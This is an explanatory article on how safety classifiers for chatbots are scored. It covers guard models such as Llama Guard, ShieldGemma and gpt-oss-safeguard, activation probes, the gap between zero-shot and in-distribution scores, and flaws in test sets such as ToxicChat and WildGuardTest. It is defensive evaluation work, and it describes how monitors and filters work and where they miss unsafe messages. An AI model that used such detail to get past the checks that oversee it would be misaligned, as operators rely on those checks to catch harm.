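# Testing safety classifiers for language models: zero-shot scores, in-distribution scores and whether they can be reproduced

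## What a safety classifier does and how it is scored

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail model, is a model that labels a message to or from a large language model as safe or unsafe. The label depends on a policy, or taxonomy, which lists harm categories, such as illegal weapons or self-harm, with rules for what violates each one. A company that runs a chatbot can use the label to block a message, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Developers usually publish test scores when they release a classifier, but people who run the same classifier themselves often get different scores. Sometimes one side has made a mistake, but the score also depends on which messages the classifier labelled, what it had to judge about them and which formula the tester used.

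*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper proposing a new design for guard models, describes the usual setup. The classifier takes a text x, which can be a user's prompt, a model's response, or both together. It estimates p(y | x), the probability of each verdict y ("safe" or "unsafe") given that text.

Judging the prompt and judging the response are separate tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo, where the question is safe but the answer is not. The reverse happens when someone asks for something dangerous and the model declines. *Llama Guard* separates the tasks because users mostly ask for information while models mostly supply it, a distinction that moderation tools built for social media did not make. For Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*,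 a prompt breaks the policy if it contains or seeks harmful content, whereas a response breaks it only if the chatbot itself produced such content, with the user's message serving only as context.

Some classifiers give a third verdict, on whether the response is a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the need for it with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a harm label cannot show that a chatbot is refusing innocent questions.

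Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that checking the prompt can stop a bad request before the operator pays for an answer, while checking the response may force the operator to hold text back until the check finishes. Some products use only one of these checks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks only prompts, so it has no response score.

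### The kinds in use in 2026

Most well-known safety classifiers are language models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples, to give a verdict. Meta built Llama Guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 13,997 prompts and responses that its in-house red team labelled under six harm categories. Google trained ShieldGemma, which comes in three sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, mainly on synthetic text that human raters labelled. The Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its 86,759 training items include many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. Qwen3Guard has the largest training set of the four, with over 1.19 million samples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions, one that labels a finished text and one that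 labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ.

A newer kind of classifier takes its policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes a policy into the model's input, and the model reasons step by step before it outputs a label. The operator can therefore change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach where harms are new or changing, labelled samples are scarce, and a slow answer is acceptable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that running the reasoning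 model over all of a platform's content is hard to afford. Smaller models that read a policy have since appeared. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents one for text and images with 3 billion parameters, and *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes one with 1.7 billion that scores several categories in a single pass.

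These kinds overlap. Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as part of the input, and Meta trained it to apply only the categories on that list. In some training examples, the developers deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the correct label to "safe".

Hosted moderation services run on the provider's machines and return results for text the customer sends. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its free moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. It can return separate results for a model's input and output. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating. The upgrades also matter for testing, because a test result may describe a model that customers can no longer use a few months later.

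Small classifiers and probes require the least computation. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) offer guard models with fewer than 100 million parameters, roughly a seventieth of Llama Guard's size. A probe is an even smaller classifier, trained on the hidden states of the chatbot it monitors, which are the internal numbers the chatbot already computes to predict its next word. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's hidden state by a learned set of weights and averages the results over the whole message. Anthropic found that these linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, while adding almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a millionfold reduction in computation.

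Operators can also combine different kinds of classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for cyberattack requests that classified clear cases itself and passed uncertain ones to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. The published score for such a system measures the combination, so testing either part alone would not reproduce it.

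### From a first token to a score

A label is enough to block a message, but a tester usually wants a score that ranks messages from least to most suspect. A language model can provide one with almost no extra computation, because at every step it already assigns a probability to each token it could output next. Llama Guard is trained to begin every answer with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token in its vocabulary, so the score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token.

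ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a message violates a given rule. Its developers turn the two probabilities into a score like this:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token. A temperature T above 1 moves the score towards one half, as does a positive α. For their published results, Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 and α to 0, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. With α at 0.1, the same model output would score 0.70.

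ShieldGemma checks for one harm type per question, so its overall score is the highest it gives across the harm types. Inan and colleagues also took the highest category score as the overall score for each commercial service they tested.

A first-token score is harder to get from some classifiers. A model that reasons first gives its verdict only after its reasoning. Artificial Analysis had gpt-oss-safeguard return its verdict in a fixed format and extracted a plain safe-or-unsafe label. Access to token probabilities can also be an obstacle. Inan and colleagues treated GPT-4 as having no usable probability, but the following year Zeng and colleagues obtained the log probability of its first token and scored it like the other models.

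### The metrics

By convention, "positive" means unsafe. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe message that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe message that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe message that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe message that it lets through.

Take 1,000 messages of which 200 are unsafe. The classifier catches 160 of the unsafe ones and raises 40 false alarms.

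| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 160 (TP) | 40 (FN) | 200 |
| Safe messages | 40 (FP) | 760 (TN) | 800 |

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40/800 = 5% |
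| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40/200 = 20% |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 760/800 = 95% |

The 40 false alarms are a fifth of everything flagged, which is what a reviewer working through the flags will notice, but only a twentieth of the safe messages, which is closer to the experience of ordinary users. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 92%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that labels everything safe would score 80% on this set without catching any unsafe messages.

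F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is low when either of them is low. A classifier that flags all 1,000 messages has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.60, but F1 is only 0.33. F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so true negatives don't affect it. If a classifier has a false positive rate of 5% on these messages, adding 10,000 harmless messages that it correctly lets through lowers that rate to about 0.4% but leaves F1 unchanged.

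All of these numbers assume a threshold, the score above which a message counts as unsafe. Two other metrics summarise every threshold at once. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls:

AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall), with recall running from 0 to 1

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate:

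AUROC = ∫ TPR d(FPR), with the false positive rate running from 0 to 1

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

A small example shows how AUPRC and AUROC differ. Six messages, sorted from highest score to lowest, are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe, safe, safe. Testers commonly compute AUPRC as average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each unsafe message. Precision is 1/1 at the first message and 2/3 at the third, so the average is 0.83. AUROC is the share of pairs of one unsafe and one safe message in which the unsafe message scores higher. This holds for seven of the eight pairs, so AUROC is 0.875.

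Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps an operator pick a threshold. AUPRC is not interchangeable with F1, and the same model can score differently on each. On ToxicChat, a public set of real users' prompts to a chatbot, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an F1 of 0.694 at its best threshold and an AUPRC of 0.782.

### Why one classifier has many truthful scores

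Developers fit a classifier to a training set and measure it on a test set, which should contain no messages from the training set. Each set comes from a distribution, meaning the pattern behind the data, which includes who writes the messages, their subjects and length, and the labelling rules. Meta randomly split its labelled data 3:1 into training and test sets, so Llama Guard's own test set follows the same distribution as its training set. On that test set, Llama Guard's AUPRC is 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. It is 0.847 on OpenAI's public moderation set, which consists of text from the web, and 0.626 on ToxicChat. The type of test explains much of the difference between these scores.

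A classifier's score depends on the task, even on the same test set. On the WildGuard team's own test set, Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9 (out of 100) for judging prompts and 75.4 for judging responses. The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's public set, but it scored 46.3% when OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right.

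Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on how its "controversial" label is counted, since a two-class test has only safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts a controversial message as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labelling rules, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt datasets and discloses that it used the better mode for each one. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. If either mode is used for all seven datasets, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, another classifier in the same comparison.

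## Deciding what a score tests: own test set, zero-shot, few-shot or fine-tuned

A classifier's score depends heavily on how much information about the test data it was given in training or in its prompt. The training data may include similar messages labelled in the same way, and the prompt may contain the dataset's policy or some worked examples. Published tests fall into five types, listed here from the least information to the most.

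| Type of test | What the classifier gets from the target dataset |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot with its own policy | Nothing |
| Adapted zero-shot | The dataset's policy, in the prompt |
| Few-shot | The policy and a few labelled examples, in the prompt |
| Fine-tuned on the target | The dataset's training split, which changes the classifier's weights |
| Developer's own held-out split | Training data from the same pool, labelled under the developer's own policy |

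The last two are both in-distribution tests. A team that fine-tunes on ToxicChat trains its classifier on other people's labelling decisions, while a team that tests on its own held-out split chose the harm categories, collected the messages and instructed the labellers itself. Meta's labellers also discarded badly formatted items before the data was split, so Llama Guard's own test set is cleaner than the traffic an operator would send it.

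The term "zero-shot" causes confusion because language-model researchers often use it to mean only that the prompt contains no worked examples. Inan and colleagues use it this way when they label every Llama Guard score in their main results table zero-shot, including the 0.945 on Meta's own test set, although the model had trained on about 10,500 items from the same pool. Someone who wants to know how a classifier will handle unfamiliar messages needs a score that is zero-shot in the stricter sense, meaning the classifier has seen no examples from the dataset in training or in its prompt.

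### The Llama Guard experiments

The 2023 Llama Guard paper ran all five types of test on one model, and later papers, including ShieldGemma's, reused parts of its method.

Inan and colleagues built the dataset from the first message of each conversation in human preference data published by Anthropic. An internal Llama model wrote the responses, cooperating with some requests and refusing others. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts, and nearly half were unsafe. The test set is a random quarter of the labelled pairs, about 3,500, so its prompts, responses and labels came from the same sources as the training data. A high score on this set shows that the classifier learned Meta's policy well, but is weak evidence of how it would handle messages from elsewhere.

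For comparison, Inan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a Google service that scores the toxicity of online comments. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
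| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Scores in this table are safer to compare within a column than across a row, because AUPRC also depends on the share of unsafe messages, which differs between the datasets. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard leads OpenAI's service by 0.181. On OpenAI's set it trails by 0.009, but there OpenAI's service has the advantage of having trained on data with the same characteristics. The fairest comparison is on ToxicChat, the only dataset that none of the three systems had trained on. Llama Guard leads there by 0.038, about a fifth of its margin on Meta's own prompts.

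When classifiers are scored on single harm categories, a difference in policy can look like a difference in skill. On Meta's prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard has an AUPRC of 0.798 and OpenAI's service 0.035. On controlled substances, the figures are 0.944 and 0.085. OpenAI's service had no category for either subject, so it was not designed to detect them. Some of these scores are also based on very few messages. The full dataset contains 166 unsafe prompts about weapons and 89 about self-harm, so a random quarter would contain roughly 42 and 22.

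Inan and colleagues then used OpenAI's set to measure how much a better prompt helps. With Meta's own six categories in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised the score to 0.847. Adding two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's service. The examples included unsafe messages and hard negatives (harmless messages that resemble violations).

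Adding the policy text alone raised the score by only 0.010, which may be chance on 1,680 messages. The gain was small partly because the two policies already overlapped on much of what is unsafe, and Llama Guard only had to label each message safe or unsafe. It did worse when it also had to name the right OpenAI category, because it had not been trained to separate hate speech from hate speech that calls for violence. Adding examples helped more than adding the policy, but it also made the test few-shot instead of zero-shot. A tester who copies this method has to keep the example messages out of the scored set.

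In the last experiment, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10, 20, 50 and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they had built it from. With 20% of the data, roughly 1,000 messages, Llama Guard performed about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. Training on Meta's policy had therefore helped the model learn a different policy later. This matters to an operator who wants to adapt an existing classifier with a small labelled set.

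Llama 2's starting score in that comparison is less informative. Before fine-tuning, the model didn't answer "safe" or "unsafe" at all, so Inan and colleagues recorded its AUPRC as zero. It may still have had some ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Meta did not release the version fine-tuned on ToxicChat, so anyone who downloads Llama Guard gets the model that scored 0.626.

### When the classifier has no policy of its own

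Llama Guard learned one policy in training, which a tester could replace. With models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, the operator is expected to supply a policy every time. Mistral describes moderation with Shieldstral as answering questions, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. To test these models zero-shot, the tester has to choose or write a policy, and that choice can change the score a great deal.

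OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of testing OpenAI's models in three ways. OpenAI made the two safeguard models from its general-purpose gpt-oss models, and internally it uses a model called Safety Reasoner for the same job as the safeguard models.

| Model | Internal multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
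|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores look low because an answer counts as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. If there were five policies and a model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right 47% of the time (0.86⁵). At 80% per policy, the figure would be 33%. The 14-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the model it came from would then correspond to a gap of about six points per policy. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each item had, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why the extra training seems to matter much more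 on the internal test than on the public sets, where it adds 2.5 to 4.2 points.

The two public tests differ in type. For the moderation set, OpenAI supplied its internal safety policies, with one adapted to allow for later changes. OpenAI had also released that dataset and based the labels on its own categories, so this is close to an adapted zero-shot test. For ToxicChat, OpenAI supplied a short handwritten prompt based on some of its internal policies, so the model did not classify the messages by ToxicChat's own rules. OpenAI's report does not list the models' training data, so a reader can't confirm that either test is strictly zero-shot.

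A later measurement suggests how much the policy text affects scores. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran both gpt-oss-safeguard models on the same 1,680-item moderation set, but with a 14-category policy written at their company, Reflection. The larger model's F1 was 61.9% and the smaller one's 72.0%, compared with 82.9% for both in OpenAI's report. When Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose original labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, the scores rose to 74.3% and 83.1%. This eliminated the smaller model's shortfall, which suggests that the policy was the main cause, but the larger model remained 8.6 points below OpenAI's figure. Other details of the two runs may also have differed. Ovalle and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting and counted every unusable answer as an error.

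Some newer benchmarks therefore hold back policies as well as messages from training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers, has one test split for policy families used in training and another for policy definitions absent from training. It also pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A classifier that ignores the policy and judges only the image would fail every pair, even if it is good at recognizing harm in general.

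*UniGuard* (2026) uses two text benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, to test classifiers on unseen policies. Its 0.6-billion-parameter classifier beats a Qwen3Guard model of the same size by 60.52 F1 points on PolicyGuardBench and 18.26 on DynaBench. However, Qwen3Guard has a fixed policy, so the 60-point gap probably shows mainly that a classifier with a fixed policy does badly when tested on following a different one.

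Older datasets often have no policy text that a tester can paste into a prompt. *LPG*, a 2026 paper on another policy-reading classifier, tested it on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, two public datasets without such text. The classifier's developers wrote policy lists for the individual items, based on each dataset's categories. This makes the test adapted zero-shot, but another team might write different policies. The paper rightly claims only that its F1 of 84.09 on WildGuardTest is the best among models for which the dataset is out-of-distribution, which excludes classifiers trained on WildGuard's own data.

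### Tuned models ranked against untuned ones

Many results tables compare a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test set with classifiers that were not. Even if all the scores are correct, the ranking may be of little use to an operator choosing a model.

Google's developers drew ShieldGemma's 10,500 training examples and 4,500 test examples from the same pool. ShieldGemma beat GPT-4 by a wide margin at identifying individual harm types on that test set, but the *ShieldGemma* paper states that the comparison is "less favorable for GPT-4", which had no specific training for the task. GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too. A person might well do the same, since much hate speech harasses someone. The boundary between the two categories is a convention of the dataset, which ShieldGemma could learn from thousands of labelled examples.

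The advantage is much smaller when the question is only whether a message is unsafe. On prompts from Google's test set, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an F1 of 0.828 and GPT-4 has 0.810.

The same results table also mixes types of test within each row. ShieldGemma's score on Google's own test set comes from a held-out split. Its score on OpenAI's moderation set is adapted zero-shot, because the developers used OpenAI's category definitions. They used ShieldGemma's own policy on ToxicChat. Many of the competitors' scores on these two public sets came from earlier papers, where other people had chosen the prompts.

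Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) make a more lopsided comparison in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*. They merged ten human-labelled datasets on hate speech, slurs, sexism, protest and emotion into one collection of about 263,000 items, and converted the original labels to safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 model on 90% of the collection to make SafePhi. On the remaining 10%, SafePhi scored a macro F1 of 0.89 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items). OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, which were not trained on the collection, scored 0.77 and 0.74.

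Part of SafePhi's lead could come from recognising which dataset a message came from. All 48,823 training items from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, count as safe, while 98.2% of items in the slur dataset count as unsafe. Based on the paper's class counts, a rule that knows only the source dataset and always guesses that dataset's more common label would have a macro F1 of about 0.81, higher than either untuned moderator. SafePhi wasn't given source labels, but unlike OpenAI's service and Llama Guard, it could learn each source's style and typical label during fine-tuning.

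SafePhi's lead mostly disappears on datasets from outside the collection.

| Test set (macro F1) | SafePhi | OpenAI's service | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out 10% of its own collection | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| HateCheck | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| OffensiveLang | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| OLID | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

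The strongest untuned moderators had an average macro F1 of 0.92 on another test set, the machine-written GPT HateCheck. SafePhi caught up with them after further fine-tuning on 10% of that dataset. Machlovi and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is easy and that the moderators' high scores deserve suspicion. That may be true, but SafePhi's improvement is also what one would expect when a model moves from a zero-shot test to an in-distribution one.

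It is fairer to report the two kinds of result separately, as Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) partly did in *LoRA-Guard*. Their method adds a small set of trainable weights to a chatbot so that it can also serve as its own safety classifier. They trained some versions on ToxicChat and others on OpenAI's moderation set, then tested each version on both. The scores below are the median AUPRC over three training runs.

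| Chatbot used | ToxicChat, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on OpenAI's set | OpenAI's set, trained on OpenAI's set | OpenAI's set, trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Models trained on ToxicChat lost at most 0.04 when tested on OpenAI's set. Models trained on OpenAI's set transferred very badly to ToxicChat, and the Llama 3 version's result also varied by 0.30 between runs. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that ToxicChat may contain the kinds of harm found in OpenAI's set but not the reverse, and note that some ToxicChat prompts are jailbreaks. The amount of data may also matter, since they trained on 4,096 items from ToxicChat but only about 1,000 from OpenAI's set. A zero-shot result on a single outside dataset would not have shown this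 asymmetry, and the method would have looked either robust or useless depending on the direction tested.

Their main ToxicChat table still ranks different kinds of scores together, placing the tuned models, at 0.88 to 0.91, beside an untuned Llama Guard at 0.63, a figure copied from Meta's paper. Meta's score covers prompts alone, whereas Elesedy and colleagues classified each prompt together with its response. The table also includes a fully fine-tuned Llama Guard, at 0.81, which they read off a chart in Meta's paper. When both models are fine-tuned, the gap between Llama Guard and the best version of their own model shrinks from 0.28 to about 0.10.

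Llama Guard wasn't tuned on OpenAI's dataset, but with OpenAI's categories in its prompt it had an AUPRC of 0.82 there, against 0.82 to 0.83 for the models trained on that dataset. Its F1 was also well above their 0.49 to 0.56. The printed F1 of 0.77 can't be right, though, because the precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.73 beside it give 0.74.

By 2026 some papers mark the type of test in the results table. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of one classifier, each on a different dataset, and shaded each version's score on the dataset it was trained on. The version trained on ToxicChat has an F1 of 83.69 on ToxicChat and 73.80 on WildGuardMix. The version trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 88.87 on WildGuardMix and 69.25 on ToxicChat. A footnote identifies competing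 classifiers that were trained on all three datasets, so all their scores are in-distribution.

Even the shaded scores cover unequal cases. GuardReasoner-8B, one of the competitors trained on the mixture, scores 74.80 on ToxicChat, nearly nine points below the version that Islam and colleagues trained on ToxicChat alone. The models differ in other ways, but a small share of familiar data in a large mixture may help much less than training on familiar data alone.

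### Placing a published score

These questions are enough to place most scores.

1. Did the developers train on messages from the same source as the test set? If so, the test is in-distribution. It is a held-out split if they also made the dataset, and a fine-tuned test if someone else did.
2. If not, what did the prompt contain? Examples from the dataset make the test few-shot, and the dataset's policy alone makes it adapted zero-shot. With neither, it is zero-shot with the classifier's own policy or one that the tester chose.
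3. Did the competing models have the same training data and the same policy, and did the same team run them?
4. Did the testers remove or relabel any items?

Reflection released Iris Content Guard in November 2026. It scores each message for 14 harm categories and needs no policy in its prompt because it learned Reflection's policy in training. Ovalle and colleagues report F1 scores of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on responses, measured on Iris Safety Evaluations, a benchmark that Reflection built.

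Ovalle and colleagues do not describe this benchmark as a random split of the training data, and they used different language models to label its responses than to label the training data. But the benchmark and the training data both follow Reflection's policy, so the test is closest to a developer's own held-out split. Six of the seven competitors had that policy in their prompts, which makes their scores adapted zero-shot. Qwen3Guard used its built-in policy. Ovalle and colleagues ran all of the models themselves, which avoids the problem of copied scores, but they still compared one model trained on the policy with others that at most had it in their prompts. On requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a strong general-purpose model, nearly matched the trained model with a score of 88.5%. On responses, the best competitor scored 81.3%.

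The paper also reports scores on ten public test sets, and these scores are not all of the same type. Reflection's training data included messages from WildGuardMix and Aegis v2, so the scores on the matching test sets are not zero-shot, even though Reflection removed duplicates of public test items from that part of its data. They aren't quite ordinary fine-tuned scores either, because the training targets for these messages came from a larger Reflection model. Iris therefore learned what the messages look like, but not necessarily the datasets' own labelling rules. The paper doesn't name OpenAI's moderation set as a source of training data, so the F1 of 79.8% there looks like a zero-shot score with Iris's own policy. This isn't certain, because some of the labelled training data came from public training sets that the paper doesn't name.

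Filtering the test sets changes the ranking. Ovalle and colleagues report scores on each public set before and after filtering. Two language models judged every item by Reflection's policy, and the team removed an item if both disagreed with its original label. This took out 16.0% of the requests and 16.2% of the responses, mostly items originally labelled harmful. The two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, are also among the models being compared, which the paper acknowledges.

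| Mean F1 | Iris | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, whole sets | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| Requests, filtered | 0.941 | 0.874 |
| Responses, whole sets | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| Responses, filtered | 0.933 | 0.904 |

Shieldstral is slightly ahead of Iris on the whole request sets and clearly ahead on the whole response sets, even though its prompt contained Reflection's policy rather than the datasets' own. Iris leads on both when the sets are filtered to keep only labels that fit the policy it was built for. The filtered scores are more useful for an operator who plans to adopt Reflection's 14 categories unchanged. For an operator with a different policy, the whole-set scores are a better guide, though testing Shieldstral with that operator's policy in the prompt would be better still.

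## Choosing test sets and matching their labels to the classifier's policy

Even a strictly zero-shot score measures only agreement with the test set's labels. If the labellers followed a different policy from the classifier's, a low score may mean that the classifier made mistakes or that it applied its own policy correctly. Before choosing a test set, a tester should find out where its messages came from and what the labellers had to decide.

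### The datasets in common use

Rao and colleagues list class counts for the test sets they used in the WildGuard paper, and the Qwen Team later used much the same sets. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

| Test set | Items | Share unsafe | What the labels judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, human-labelled test items | 2,853 | 12.7% | Prompts |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 1,680 | 31.1% | Single texts, which testers treat as prompts |
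| WildGuardTest, prompts | 1,756 | 46.1% | Prompts |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 1,766 | 16.9% | Responses |
| Aegis, first version | 359 | 64.9% | Prompts |
| BeaverTails, test subset | 3,021 | 57.4% | Responses |
| XSTest with added responses | 446 | 17.5% | Responses |

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a sample of the opening messages that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Its 10,166 messages are split at random into training and test halves. About 7% are toxic under a definition that other researchers had written for offensive language on social media.

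Lin and colleagues labelled some messages without having people read them. They ran the first batch through Perspective and marked every message that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic. In a trial on 720 messages, this cut-off missed one of the 48 toxic messages. They considered that acceptable, but with so few toxic messages the true miss rate could be as high as 11%. They then scored classifiers only on the human-labelled part of the test half, as Rao and colleagues did later. Toxic messages make up 12.7% of that part, but only about 7% of all the roughly 5,080 test messages. The same classifier will have lower precision on the full set if it flags any of the extra messages, because they are all labelled non-toxic.

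The dataset also has two releases, 1123 (November 2023) and 0124 (January 2024), and testers should record which one they downloaded. Even the first publications gave slightly different toxicity rates, 7.10% in the paper and 7.18% in Lin and colleagues' announcement of the dataset, a gap of about eight messages.

Four researchers labelled ToxicChat. The paper describes a strict majority rule, which required at least three of the four to agree, but it also describes a process in which two people saw each message and discussed any conflict. The majority rule may have applied only to the trial, where agreement was 96.11%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each flagged 7% of messages at random would agree on about 87% of them. If 96.11% is the agreement between pairs, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

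Some disagreements with ToxicChat's labels occur because the classifier applies a different policy. In an audit of such cases, *CourtGuard* (2026) describes items with an empty chatbot response, which are safe under a policy about responses even if the user's message was toxic. Jailbreak attempts that the chatbot refused caused similar conflicts. ToxicChat has a separate label for jailbreaking, so testers also have to decide how to combine the two labels into one verdict.

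OpenAI's moderation set has a yes-or-no label for each of eight categories, which cover sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. It has no category for weapons, drugs or fraud, so flagging a text about buying drugs counts as a false positive unless the text also fits one of the eight.

WildGuardTest is mostly machine-written. Rao and colleagues generated direct requests and jailbreaks, paired them with chatbot responses, and paid three people to judge each pair. They kept the majority label, dropped items on which no two people agreed, and used GPT-4 to find labels to review. The annotators' kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. For prompts, this means two annotators agreed roughly 78% of the time. Majority voting makes the final labels more reliable than that, but a lead of one or two points on this test is still weak evidence that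 one classifier is better. The paper gives 1,725 pairs in its text but 1,756 labelled prompts in its table, so the downloaded items are worth counting.

The annotators also had to judge each response independently of the user's message. A short reply such as "yes, that would work" could count as harmless under this rule but harmful under ShieldGemma's, which takes the user's message into account.

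The first Aegis set takes its prompts from Anthropic's human preference data, and its human labellers could mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution". Aegis 2.0 has about 34,000 items and combines human labels with response labels from a panel of language models. Testers use it for both prompts and responses. The two versions are separate datasets, so a results table that lists only "Aegis" is ambiguous.

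BeaverTails pairs prompts from earlier safety datasets with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Human labellers judged the responses under 14 harm categories. The labels do not apply to the prompts, so BeaverTails is unsuitable for testing a classifier that reads only prompts.

XSTest and OR-Bench test for false alarms. XSTest mixes short, safe prompts that sound dangerous because of a word or phrase with prompts that really are unsafe. Rao and colleagues added responses to XSTest and paid people to label them. In their text, 368 of the 446 responses are harmful and 78 are benign, but in their table the numbers are reversed. The table is almost certainly right. If 368 responses were harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.90, but Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which tends to flag too much, scored only 0.53.

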